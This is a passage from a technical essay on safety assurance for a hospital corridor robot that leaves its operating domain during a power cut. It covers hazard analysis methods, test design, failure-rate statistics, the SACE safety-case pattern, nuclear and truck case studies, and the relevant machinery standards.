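The corridor robot's makers can plan for a blackout only if someone thinks of it before the robot starts work. Hawkins and colleagues therefore ask for a written description of the surroundings outside the ODM, and suggest a table comparing them with those inside it.

| Feature | Inside the ODM | During a power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 100 to 1,000 lux | 1 lux, or none until the emergency lamps come on |
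| People | Walk at normal speed | Feel their way along walls, carry torches or sit down to wait |
| Doors | Open automatically | May stay shut |
| Help | An operator answers over the wireless network | The network may be down |
| Sound | Ordinary ward noise | Alarms may drown out the robot's warning tone |

The engineers who built the detector could fill in the row on light. They would probably need help from a porter or the hospital's fire officer to fill in the others. Hawkins and colleagues want people who know the surroundings to take part.

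### Two ways to search for hazards

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team combines each property of the system or its surroundings with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "late", then discusses what each combination would mean and what it could lead to. A row for corridor lighting might look like this.

| HAZOP field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | Corridor lighting |
| Guide word | No |
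| Deviation | The mains lamps go out while the robot is driving |
| Causes | Power cut, tripped circuit breaker, someone uses the wrong switch |
| Consequences | The robot hits a person it cannot detect, or stops in a fire doorway |
| Existing safeguard | The light sensor triggers a stop |
| Action | Check that the stop works without mains power, and test it with someone approaching |

The guide word "late" might prompt someone to ask about the delay between the mains failing and the emergency lamps coming on, when the corridor could be completely dark.

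*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) adds guide words for learned software, including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". Chambers, a scientist at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, applied them to a factory vehicle that might mistake a reflective floor for open space. A companion worksheet scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores. Misreading the scene in unfamiliar light gets 9 × 5 × 7 = 315, the highest of the four failures listed. The scores are judgements in a conceptual example. They help a team decide what to examine first but do not measure how often such failures happen.

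System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the commands that control the robot. For each command, the analyst asks whether it would be dangerous to give it, omit it, give it at the wrong time, or apply it for too long or too briefly.

| STPA step | Entry for corridor lighting |
|---|---|
| Loss | The robot injures someone |
| Hazard | The robot moves towards a person it cannot detect |
| Command | Stop |
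| Unsafe control action | The controller gives no stop command when the corridor ahead is dark and a person is in the way |
| Causal scenario | The light sensor is under the only working lamp, and the detector returns an empty list |
| Requirement | The controller must stop the robot unless it has current evidence that the area ahead is lit |

In this scenario, no part of the robot has failed. A HAZOP team might find the same problem by considering what happens when only some of the lamps work. Using both methods gives the makers two chances to notice the problem.

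### Reading the figures in a warehouse analysis

*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), presented at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology workshop in March 2026, applies STPA to a warehouse robot. Negri, who heads a robotics safety centre at Amazon Robotics, identified nine unsafe control actions. In one, the robot starts moving again as soon as its software's confidence recovers, although a person is still 0.8 metres away.

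The slides contain many precise numbers, which are easy to mistake for results.

| Figure | What it is |
|---|---|
| Warehouse lighting is between 1,000 and 10,000 lux | An assumption about the site |
| Accuracy falls from 98.20% to 91.70% over three months after the lamps change from 4,000 to 5,500 kelvin (a bluer white) | An illustrative scenario |
| Processing delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds when 50 robots share a system designed for 20 | An illustrative scenario |
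| The robot detects at least 98% of hazards in 50,000 test scenarios | A target |
| The robot slows to 0.5 m/s or less within 2 seconds of unusual input, drift or sensor degradation | A target |

None of these figures was measured. The slides also state that the proposed design meets all eight of its safety requirements, but the analysis, design and simulation were still under way, and a 30-day pilot with ten robots had no date.

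The lamp scenario is still useful because the colour of the light can change while its level stays the same, so the warehouse could stay within its stated range while the robot's detector got worse. The corridor robot's ODM has the same gap, because it gives a range for light level, in lux, but none for colour. Its makers could add a colour range or test the detector under the replacement lamps the hospital is likely to buy.

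### Choosing lighting conditions to test

Hazard analysis produces more cases than anyone can test. Engineers can use situation coverage to choose among them. They list the features that vary, give each a few possible values, and record which combinations they have tested.

In *SCALOFT*, Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025) used this approach for a simulated drone in a mine. They chose five features with two values each, which gives 2⁵ = 32 situations. One feature was lighting, which was either normal or completely off. In total darkness, the drone's depth camera let it fly for a while and turn a corner, but it then hit a bar. None of the 32 situations includes dim or flickering light, or lights that fail during a flight, so a team could test them all without testing a blackout as it usually happens.

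A grid for the corridor robot could have five lighting patterns, four positions for a person, three speeds, three locations, and a wet or dry floor:

5 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 360 situations

Testing each combination ten times, at five minutes a trial, would take 300 hours. The makers could instead cover every pair of values, such as flicker with a wet floor, in as few as 20 trials. But they might then miss a problem that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a seated person in a doorway under a flickering lamp.

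Noise-factor analysis starts from the camera and lists whatever can spoil its images. Shahbeigi and colleagues sort 22 factors into five groups: manufacturing differences, ageing, use, environment and interactions with the rest of the system. They combine factors only within each group, which gives 252 combinations. Combining them across groups as well would give more than 80 million.

The smaller number leaves out some plausible cases. Low light belongs to the environment group and obstructions on the lens to the use group, so no grid combines them. *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection* reports that when an obstruction was combined with windscreen distortion, the loss of performance was not simply the sum of the two separate losses, which is a reason to test low light and obstructions together. The corridor robot's makers could manually add a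 test case with a smeared lens under emergency lighting.

Test results can also be used to model how often situations occur. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) calculates collision risks for a warehouse vehicle from the chance of moving between 16 situations. It excludes any situation that did not occur in testing, and acknowledges that this can omit rare dangers. If the lights stayed on throughout the corridor robot's tests, such a model would leave out the risk of a collision during a power cut at the hospital.

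### Turning off the lights

The most direct test is to switch off the corridor lights while the robot drives towards a dummy on a moving platform. The makers can choose the worst moments, such as just after the light sensor takes a reading, halfway through a turn, or with the dummy 4.8 metres away and approaching at 1.6 m/s. They record the light level, the delay before braking and the stopping distance, then compare the results with the predicted 0.4 seconds and 1.7 metres.

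Other tests examine parts of the response that a sudden blackout may not reveal.

| Test | What it is good for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the real lights | Checks the whole response, from sensor to brakes | Rare combinations, because each trial takes minutes |
| Dim the lights slowly | Shows whether the robot stops before 100 lux | Delays that matter only in a sudden change |
| Make a lamp flicker | Shows whether short dark periods escape the alarm filter | Flicker patterns that nobody tries |
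| Inject faults into the images | Repeats the same fault at an exact moment | Light sensor failures, because the room is still lit |
| Simulate the robot and corridor | Covers thousands of cases, including dangerous ones | Anything the simulation models wrongly |

Fault injection can show how errors spread. In the mine simulation, Proma, Hodge and Alexander used HAZOP guide words to choose faults. For "late", they delayed the detection of a person by three seconds, and the drone failed to slow down in time. For "unintended", they triggered a false collision warning every 20 seconds, and the drone then hit a wall. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) reports that simulated camera failures reduced one detector's average precision from 87% to 60% and another's from 89% to 57%.

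An all-black recording is a useful control because any detailed route a navigation system reports from it must be made up. Chauhan and colleagues kept their nearly black robot video for this purpose. The corridor robot's makers could also feed black images to its software and check that it reports no position.

### How well simulated darkness matches the real thing

Pais and colleagues also compared their darkened photographs with real ones taken at the same light level. When they modelled the camera's noise, the detector's scores were close to those on the real photographs. Only scaling down the brightness gave a poorer match. Some differences remained when the scoring required very accurate boxes, possibly because people had labelled the real dark images less precisely.

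Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results when they tested street-scene software on artificially altered images and on photographs taken in difficult conditions. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, they report a correlation of 0.759 between artificial and real scores across all the alterations, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was 0.867 for snow but only 0.270 between altered brightness and real night scenes. However, the standard brightness alteration makes images lighter, so its poor match with night scenes is not evidence against a careful simulation of darkness.

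Even a careful simulation may fail in the darkest conditions. *A Physics Based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low Light Raw Denoising* (2020) explains that a common noise model works well in daylight and moderately low light but does not fully describe a sensor's noise in severe darkness. The noise model in *ELVIS* (2025) leaves out the effects of compression and in-camera processing because these differ between cameras.

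Those omitted effects can change how a robot fails. Rajule and colleagues ran a navigation program on dark video with 8 bits per pixel value. It kept only seven of the 1,605 pictures for its map and reported no problem. When run on dark 14-bit raw images of different scenes, it detected that it had lost its position and tried to recover it more than 300 times in each run. If the corridor robot's camera produced 8-bit images, a simulation that used raw ones might predict an obvious failure where the real robot would fail silently.

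The makers could reduce this risk by using the robot's real camera in a darkened laboratory while a computer simulates the robot's movement. They should also repeat a sample of the simulated cases in the corridor, because a simulation that matches the corridor at 50 lux may not match it at 1 lux.

### What 300 successful trials show

Suppose the makers run 300 independent blackout trials and the robot stops correctly every time. If its true failure rate per blackout is p, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result supports at 95% confidence:

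(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099

The failure rate is therefore probably below about 1%. Smaller tests support much weaker claims. In *AsterNav* (2026), a drone that navigates in the dark completed 14 of 15 flights without a collision in each of two indoor scenes. By the same reasoning, its failure rate in either scene could be as high as about 28%.

The trials also have to represent the blackouts the robot will encounter. Repeating one test 300 times in the same spot shows that the robot handles that test reliably, but gives little evidence about how it will perform elsewhere. Trials at deliberately chosen moments are good for finding faults, while trials at random times and places are better for estimating a failure rate. If the makers change the braking software after trial 200, the earlier successes may not apply to the new version.

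Safety standards express failure limits in different units. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function needed no more than once a year, each SIL limits the chance that the function fails when needed. ISO 13849, a machinery standard, uses performance levels, which limit dangerous failures per hour.

| Requirement | Dangerous failures must be below | Failure-free testing needed at 95% confidence |
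|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, SIL 2 | 1 in 100 uses | 299 trials |
| IEC 61508, SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 uses | 2,995 trials |
| ISO 13849, level d | 1 in a million hours | 3 million hours, or about 342 years |

The 300 trials just reach the SIL 2 figure, but they would not be enough for the rating, because the standard also sets requirements for the hardware and for how engineers develop the system.

A target for collisions can be stricter still. For a person who unexpectedly enters a factory vehicle's path, Chambers uses an example target of one collision in a million years. Suppose the corridor robot meets one blackout a year, fails in 1% of them, and has a person in its way 2% of the time:

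1 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 collisions a year

That is one in 5,000 years, or 200 times the target. To demonstrate the target rate by testing alone, the makers would need about 60,000 blackout trials without a failure, which would take 5,000 hours at five minutes each.

Evidence about other protective measures has to fill the gap. Chambers's example gives a safety laser scanner a 1-in-100 chance of failing when needed. If the corridor robot had one and it failed independently of the light sensor, the rate would fall to 0.000002 collisions a year, twice the target. But both devices stop the robot through the same brakes. If one in ten failures to stop were a brake failure, the scanner could not help in those cases:

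0.0002 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.000022

This is 22 times the target, so the makers would gain more from better brakes than from a second scanner. They could use brakes that grip when the power goes off, and obtain the manufacturer's failure data.

A person with a stop button should count for little as a safeguard. Chambers's example assumes that a remote operator fails to intervene one time in ten when a vehicle makes a navigation error. A blackout leaves too little time to intervene, and *AsterNav* reports that darkness made it even harder for an operator to follow the drone and stop it in time.

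### Excursions that nobody imagined

All these methods start from a list, and Hawkins and colleagues concede that only features outside the ODM "which can be imagined can be analysed". Suppose a heating pipe bursts and fills the hospital corridor with steam. The light sensor still reads 180 lux, the camera image is a pale blur, and the detector returns an empty list. Nobody mentioned steam in the HAZOP, so the basic corridor robot keeps driving at 1.5 m/s.

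A generic monitor, such as an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, might raise an alarm because the image looks unfamiliar. Some monitors that sound general still depend on a list of known problems. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) scores a camera's health from problems such as blur, glare and a blocked lens. It multiplies their effects because an average could hide one severe problem. Steam would lower the score only if it resembled a problem on the list.

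Alarm thresholds may not transfer to new conditions either. Rajule and colleagues found a measure that, with a threshold of 0.65, flagged 9 of 11 failed navigation runs and none of 55 working ones. On a different robot, a healthy walk scored 0.72, which would have caused a false alarm.

Conservative defaults do not require the robot to identify the cause of a problem. For example, a simple controller that allows full speed only after a recent clear scan would slow the robot if steam blocked its laser. But a default will not trigger if the readings look normal when the situation is not, and it may not work even when triggered. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* warns that a fallback may be unsuitable for the robot's current load or surroundings. The corridor robot might stop in 1.125 metres on a dry floor but slide further with a heavy load on a floor wet from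 the steam.

Planning can also limit the harm from a failure whose cause nobody knows. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) separately considers the dangers from a robot's body, the object it carries and that object's contents. A robot carrying hot soup should keep away from people because any mistake could scald someone. The hospital could likewise send hot drinks along a route without waiting areas.

Limits on speed and force are the most dependable protection against collisions with an unforeseen cause, because they work even if the robot detects nothing unusual. At 0.3 m/s, the corridor robot has one twenty-fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 1.5 m/s. But the limit has to apply all the time, because a robot that slows down only after recognising a problem still depends on recognition. A permanent limit of 0.3 m/s would lengthen a trip along a 60-metre corridor from 40 seconds to 200. The makers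 could instead limit the motors' pushing force everywhere and apply the speed limit only in crowded areas. Neither limit would stop the robot from blocking an exit.

Field data can reveal unforeseen events to add to the list, but only after they have happened and may have hurt someone. These events show up sooner in larger fleets. If each robot encounters a certain kind of event once in ten years, a hospital with 20 robots will see about two a year, while a manufacturer with 1,000 robots in service will see about 100.

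The records can also suggest how much remains undiscovered. A statistical method called Good–Turing estimation uses the number of event types that have occurred exactly once. If a fleet has recorded 200 excursions, and six of them are the only examples of their type, the chance that the next one will be new is about:

6 / 200 = 3%

This assumes that future conditions resemble past ones and that the fleet records its excursions. A robot that drove through steam without detecting anything wrong would leave no entry in a log of alarms. The makers could have each robot save occasional images and sensor readings during apparently normal driving, then have people check them for excursions the robots missed.

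## The safety argument, claim by claim

G7 is the claim that the corridor robot remains sufficiently safe outside its operating context. The light threshold, stopping distance, handover plan and test results are all relevant, but they support G7 only if an argument connects them. Hawkins and colleagues provide a pattern for that argument, a tree of claims worded generally so that makers can adapt it to their own robot.

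```
G7  The robot remains sufficiently safe outside its operating context
 |
 +-- G7.1  It is aware when it is leaving its ODM
 |    +-- G7.4  It interprets the boundary appropriately
 |    +-- G7.5  Its makers have dealt with recognition failures
 |         +-- G7.6  They have identified all the hazardous ones
 |         +-- G7.7  They have provided enough mitigation for each
 |
 +-- G7.2  It has a strategy that keeps it sufficiently safe outside
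 |    +-- G7.8   The makers have identified the hazardous scenarios
 |    +-- G7.9   The strategy minimises the risk of those scenarios
 |    +-- G7.10  The robot carries out the strategy
 |
 +-- G7.3  It remains safe while crossing the boundary
      +-- G7.11  The makers have identified the unsafe transitions
      |    +-- G7.13  They found them by analysing a transition model
      |    +-- G7.14  The model is correct
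      +-- G7.12  They have minimised the risk of those transitions
```

Each claim at the end of a branch needs evidence, which comes from six documents.

| Document | What it contains | Claims it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation of the ODM boundary | The readings that the robot treats as the boundary, with any approximations | G7.4 |
| Boundary assessment report | Ways the robot could misjudge the boundary, and the remedies | G7.6, G7.7 |
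| Out-of-context analysis report | Hazardous scenarios outside the ODM, and the limits of the analysis | G7.8 |
| Strategy justification report | Reasons why the chosen response reduces the risk enough | G7.9 |
| Outside-ODM verification report | Tests or proofs that the robot responds as planned | G7.10 |
| Transition assessment report | The four-state model, the unsafe transitions and the remedies | G7.12, G7.13, G7.14 |

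Three claims depend on the transition assessment report, so a mistake in its model would weaken all three. G7.4 also needs a written justification that takes account of what the robot's sensors can detect.

The shorter argument in the University of York's guidance on vehicles is that the vehicle is safe within its defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state or hands over to a driver. This argument has no separate claim about leaving the defined conditions, although the corridor robot is most dangerous just after it leaves its own.

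### Two versions of the corridor robot

Suppose first that the corridor robot has only its camera and person detector. When the lights fail, the detector returns an empty list and the robot continues at 1.5 m/s.

The second version adds the ambient light sensor and the safety-rated laser scanner. Its makers have also tested it in the dark at up to 0.3 m/s and added that combination to the ODM.

| Claim | Camera alone | With light sensor and laser scanner |
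|---|---|---|
| G7.4: interprets the boundary appropriately | Fails, because no reading represents 100 lux | Holds: a reading below 110 lux, or a missing one, counts as dark |
| G7.6: recognition failures identified | Holds: there is only one, which is that the robot never recognises the boundary | Holds in part: the list includes a lone lamp, flicker, dust and torches, but may be incomplete |
| G7.7: enough mitigation for each | Fails | Holds for the listed failures: if a lone lamp misleads the light sensor, the scanner can still detect people |
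| G7.8: hazardous scenarios identified | Holds as far as the team can foresee them | The same, with new entries such as a seated person whose raised feet the scanner misses |
| G7.9: strategy minimises the risk | Fails, because the robot behaves the same in the dark | Holds if slow driving to a recess is the best option available |
| G7.10: robot carries out the strategy | Fails, because there is nothing to test | Holds as far as the blackout trials support it |
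| G7.13: unsafe transitions found from a model | Holds | Holds |
| G7.14: model is correct | Holds | Holds once the model includes the new boundary at 0.3 m/s |
| G7.12: risk of transitions minimised | Fails, because the robot drives on until the lights return or it hits something | Holds: the robot is back inside its ODM after about 1.6 seconds |

With the camera alone, four of the nine claims still hold: G7.6, G7.8, G7.13 and G7.14. All four concern the quality of the makers' analysis. The five that fail are about what the robot does, so it could still drive into people even if the makers had described the danger perfectly.

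The 1.6 seconds in the last row consist of 0.4 seconds to detect the blackout and 1.2 seconds to slow from 1.5 to 0.3 m/s. The scanner can detect people throughout that time.

### Recognising a loss of sensing

G7.1 looks circular for a robot whose only sensor is a camera, because the robot would have to recognise the blackout from images the blackout has ruined.

The best reply is that recognising darkness takes much less information than finding a person in it. A picture that suddenly turns black is good evidence that something is wrong. The makers of the camera-only robot could therefore support part of G7.1 by adding a brightness check, but not all of it, because automatic exposure can hide a gradual fall in light. A separate light sensor removes most of the circularity because it still works in the dark.

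Hawkins and colleagues note that, outside the ODM, the robot must still be able to perceive its surroundings well enough with its existing sensors to manage the situation. This affects G7.2 more than G7.1. How much sensing the robot needs depends on its strategy. The corridor robot can brake in a straight line without any information about the corridor, but it needs the scanner and a reliable position to reach a recess 6 metres away. A robot that loses most of its sensors should therefore have a strategy that does not depend on them, even if a more ambitious one would leave it in a better place.

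Part of the objection still holds, because G7.1 is unqualified and so covers every way of leaving the ODM, including those that no sensor on the robot can measure. If steam fills the corridor while the light sensor reads 180 lux, G7.1 is false. The makers could limit the claim to conditions that the robot monitors, such as light, speed and load, but they would then need another argument for the other conditions, perhaps one based on a permanent limit on force.

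### The first 0.4 seconds

After the power cut, the corridor robot is outside its ODM, but it does not start its strategy until it detects the change. Neither G7.1 nor G7.2 shows that the robot is safe during that delay.

This interval fits best under G7.3, which covers the moment when the robot leaves its ODM while still driving itself, but the evidence has to come from before the transition. Without a scanner, the robot is safe only if 4.8 metres of floor were clear when the lights failed, and only its driving in normal light can ensure that. The team responsible for G1, the claim about operation inside the context, may see no reason to keep that distance clear, since a robot with working lights can brake as soon as it detects someone. The makers should therefore include the clear distance in the safety requirements for normal driving and refer to it under G7.3.

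### One standard of safety or two

SACE attaches one definition of "sufficiently safe" to G0 as context, so the same definition covers operation inside and outside the ODM.

A single definition can still allow very different levels of danger. Suppose the hospital will accept one injury in a million hours of operation. The corridor robot works eight hours a day, or 2,920 hours a year, which allows 0.00292 injuries a year. If the makers assign half of that allowance to the one blackout they expect each year, the permitted chance of an injury in that blackout is:

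0.00292 / 2 = 0.00146, or about 1 in 685

The blackout lasts ten minutes, so its permitted risk per hour is about 17,500 times that of normal driving. The yearly average would meet the hospital's target, but a patient in the corridor when the lights fail might not consider a risk of 1 in 685 safe.

Some difference is reasonable, because a short excursion adds little to the total risk, and demanding the same hourly risk in a blackout could rule out a robot that makes the hospital safer overall. The definition could limit both the average risk over the robot's life and the risk during any single excursion. Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, explain that British nuclear practice treats some risks as too high to accept except in exceptional circumstances, and requires operators to reduce the others to a level "as low as reasonably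 practicable" (ALARP). Under that rule, the makers could not use their full allowance of 1 in 685 if a cheap light sensor would lower the risk.

G7.2, the claim that the robot is sufficiently safe, depends on G7.9, the claim that the strategy minimises the risk. But the lowest achievable risk may still be too high. Hawkins and colleagues explain that the strategy should minimise risk "to an acceptable level", and makers who use the pattern should add those words to G7.9.

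### Who accepts the remaining risk

The context for G7.9 includes a record of the risks each stakeholder is prepared to hold, which can change the design. For example, if the hospital agrees to keep a porter on call to move stranded robots, the makers may be able to justify a robot that stops and waits. If the hospital refuses, the robot may need to clear a fire doorway by itself, which requires the scanner.

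Patients and visitors also bear the risk, but they have not agreed to it, and many will not know that the robot exists. A written record of the makers' reasons lets a fire officer, a regulator or a patients' group see and challenge the makers' assumptions, though it does not amount to consent.

The law may also determine who is accountable for the decision. ONR advises that operators of British nuclear sites may delegate some governance tasks to their suppliers but remain legally accountable. Under the same principle, a hospital would still be responsible after the manufacturer signed the safety case.

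### A pond robot with no claim for its classifier

Anderson and Dennis wrote their safety case for a hypothetical robot that surveys a pond of spent nuclear fuel. The work was part of the Robotics and AI for Nuclear (RAIN) Hub, a British research programme. The nuclear regulator and Sellafield, which runs the country's largest nuclear site, commented on the safety case. The full argument is online as *RAIN Robot operation SC Strawman* (Anderson, 2022).

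The RAIN case has a narrower top-level claim than SACE's G0, namely that the robot is adequately safe "in the environment defined by the assumptions", provided that certain prerequisites are met. The four main claims beneath it cover the hazards, the safety requirements, the robot's compliance with them and the management of its operation. None of them corresponds to G7. The case instead relies on the pond's entry conditions and on working procedures to keep the robot within a safe operating envelope.

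The case offers two ways to prevent a collision with the pond wall or its contents.

| | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How it detects an obstacle | Whiskers around the robot press small switches | An image classifier and a separate collision sensor, such as sonar or lidar |
| What it does | Cuts power to the propellers | Steers away or reverses, under the control of formally verified rules |
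| Main weakness | Cannot avoid the first touch | Needs verification tools that were not ready for industrial use |
| When the authors expected it to be feasible | Immediately | In the medium term |

Method 2 shows how to include a learned component without depending on it. Anderson's safety case contains no claim for the image classifier. Either the classifier or the collision sensor can trigger avoidance, so the robot can still stop for an obstacle that the classifier misses. The collision sensor, together with a timer, can also override the classifier. The classifier's electronics are in a separate compartment and send signals to the decision-making unit as light, so that an electrical fault cannot spread.

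If the lights over the pond failed, the classifier might detect nothing, but the safety case would lose no evidence because it doesn't rely on the classifier. The corridor robot's makers could likewise treat the person detector as an aid and base the whole argument on the scanner. A blackout would then have little effect on G7, but the scanner would have to be good enough on its own even when the lights were on.

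The RAIN case also has gaps. An environmental monitor puts the robot into a fail-safe state when conditions leave the permitted envelope. The case's examples of such conditions include extreme temperatures, electromagnetic noise and obstacles that absorb sonar, but not lighting. The runtime monitors also take their readings from the robot's own sensors, so if dissolved material in the water distorted the sonar, the robot and its monitor could both rely on the same wrong distance. The case suggests comparing sonar with three-dimensional images, but this would help only while the camera could produce usable images.

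The potential harm is also low. According to the safety case, a collision or splash would expose a worker to an estimated dose of less than 2 millisieverts and the public to none, so the robot needs only modest reliability. In its final safe state, power to the propellers is cut, which suits a boat in an enclosed pond better than a cart that could stop in a fire doorway.

### A verified stop function in practice

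Two years later, in *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a stop function with formally verified rules. They fitted it to a four-wheeled inspection robot that runs ordinary navigation software. A separate program reads the lidar and orders a stop when an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. Another piece of software then replaces every driving command with one for zero speed.

In laboratory tests, the robot stopped every time the team moved an obstacle into its path. In simulation, the program had to intervene often, even after the team adjusted the navigation software to avoid unsafe routes.

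The proofs establish less than these tests might suggest. One shows that whenever the program records that the robot is too close to an obstacle, it eventually records that the robot has stopped. The proof sets no time limit for this, because the verification tool could not represent one. The program also records the stop as soon as it has sent the command, without checking the wheels. A second proof covers the replacement of driving commands, but in a simplified model of the software that replaces them.

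Benjumea and colleagues intend the safety program to be fully independent, with its own sensors and computer, but in their prototype it shares both with the navigation software. According to their description, normal driving resumes when no new stop signals arrive, so a crashed safety program could look the same as a clear path. For the corridor robot, a regular "safe to drive" signal would be better, because the robot would stop if the signal were missing. Benjumea and colleagues also note that stopping near a hazard may not be safe and that a full safety argument would have to define safe states and recovery.

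### An argument for driverless trucks

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* applies a similar argument to trucks that drive themselves between depots. The trucks may use motorways and slip roads, but not in heavy snow. The top-level claim is that a truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its domain. This rests partly on the claims that the truck determines each condition correctly, that it correctly decides that it has left its domain, and that this decision triggers a minimal risk manoeuvre.

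The researchers started from a general framework that had only the two claims about recognition. A truck could have satisfied both by recognising heavy snow and driving on. The researchers added the third claim for this example and said that when such an omission is found, the framework itself should be corrected. The example involves no real truck or test results, but it shows how an argument can look complete while lacking its most important step.

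SACE's pattern is more demanding in two respects. Under G7.9, the makers must give a reason to believe the response reduces risk, whereas the trucks' third claim is only that the manoeuvre takes place. A truck that stopped in a live motorway lane could satisfy that claim. SACE also requires the makers to examine the crossing of the boundary separately.

The truck argument deals better with what happens after deployment. It attaches a safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold, to individual claims. Examples are how often trucks fail to detect heavy snow and how often a manoeuvre ends in a minimal risk condition. A result beyond the threshold prompts an investigation, which may lead to a narrower domain, different sensors or a revised argument. SACE covers only work done before deployment, so the corridor robot's makers would have to add indicators themselves. For G7.1, they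 could use the stored images to measure what share of dark periods the light sensor missed.

### SACE and the robotic glovebox

A pattern can be logically sound but too expensive or vague to use. In *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics; an experience-informed review of applying SACE* (2024), Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues tried the guidance on a robotic glovebox, in which two robot arms would identify, cut, clean and pack radioactive samples. The glovebox and arms were real, but the AI that would control them was hypothetical.

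The team had completed the first two of SACE's eight stages, which define the operating context and identify hazardous scenarios, and had begun to derive requirements for the safe operating concept. It estimated that the project was about 40% complete, because much of the work falls in the first three stages. The argument for operation outside the operating context comes in stage seven, so the project had not tested G7.

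Even the first stages were too much work for the team to do for the whole machine, so it reduced the scope to four tasks: moving to a destination, grasping an object, preparing to cut a sample and classifying objects. Mulvana and colleagues expect an AI safety case to take at least as much effort as the conventional one, which would roughly double the time spent on safety assurance at first. They expect later projects to be quicker as teams gain experience.

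Writing down the operating domain helped the team consider failures and outside conditions that had not come up in earlier discussions. The team also found that simple pre-programmed behaviour could replace many of the decisions the team had planned to give to the AI. Two of the six authors had helped to write SACE, so this is not an independent evaluation, though the team is candid about the difficulties.

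The most important difficulty for excursions is checking that every relevant environmental condition has been considered. Mulvana and colleagues found no guidance in SACE on how to do this, and relied on peer review instead of a systematic method. Peer review may be adequate for a sealed box in which the operator controls the pressure, humidity and lighting. A hospital corridor has many more conditions, and the operator has much less control over them. A condition that nobody lists under G1 is unlikely to appear under G7.8 either.

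The team supplied its work to the 2023 trial by Britain's nuclear and environmental regulators, ONR and the Environment Agency. The regulators advised users to assume that the AI had failed, and also reported that operators should define and monitor the limits of the operating envelope. They suggested separate monitoring systems that could put the AI into a "safe or slow mode" if it exceeded those limits. The advice on limits and monitoring is close to G7.1 and G7.2, although it came from a discussion, not a test.

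*Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning* (Imrie and Stefanakos, 2025) describes a later project at York that used a real industrial arm with two cameras. The arm learned glovebox tasks by trial and error in simulation. The researchers analysed its possible failures, derived safety requirements from them, and built a makeshift glass wall that could cause visual problems for the cameras. They applied York's separate guidance on machine learning, and their account describes no argument for operation outside the intended conditions. So neither project provides the completed G7 argument that would show whether the pattern works for a nuclear robot.

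### What laws and standards require

From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the directive that has governed machine safety since 2009. The regulation requires manufacturers to determine the limits of a machine, including its intended use and any misuse they can reasonably foresee. A mobile machine that drives itself must either work in an enclosed zone or have devices that detect people and obstacles that could create a risk.

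Its specific provisions deal with a blackout only indirectly. Under the lighting requirement, a machine must have its own lights where their absence would cause a risk "despite ambient lighting of normal intensity", which assumes normal room lighting. Under another provision, an interruption to the machine's power supply or network connection must not create a hazardous situation. The corridor robot runs on a battery, so a hospital power cut interrupts its network connection but not its power supply. The makers would have to deal with the dark corridor under the general duty to assess foreseeable risks and the requirement to detect people.

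ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots, so the hospital robot's makers would use it mainly as a guide. It treats the loss of a safety function largely as a reliability problem and sets performance levels for functions such as stopping. Those levels concern equipment failures. A camera that works normally in a dark corridor has not failed in that sense, so a high performance level would not show that the robot could detect anyone there.

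ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, fits the corridor robot more closely because it covers vehicles that carry goods among workers. It requires a reliable system for detecting people in the vehicle's path. But it excludes trucks meant for public zones, and a corridor used by patients and visitors may count as one.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is the closest of the four to SACE's approach. It is built around a safety case, which should define the ODD and explain how the system responds when it leaves the ODD. Lighting is one of the conditions to consider. The standard sets no general threshold for acceptable risk, so makers have to justify their own. The safety performance indicators in the truck argument also come from UL 4600.

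EU type approval already requires a safety argument for road vehicles, as *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* notes. The standards cover some parts of that argument more fully than others. ISO 34503, the *Road Vehicles* standard on specifying an ODD, covers how to describe the limits of use but excludes requirements for monitoring them. A manufacturer could follow it to specify a limit of "at least 100 lux" but would need another source for how the vehicle should detect that the light has fallen below that limit.
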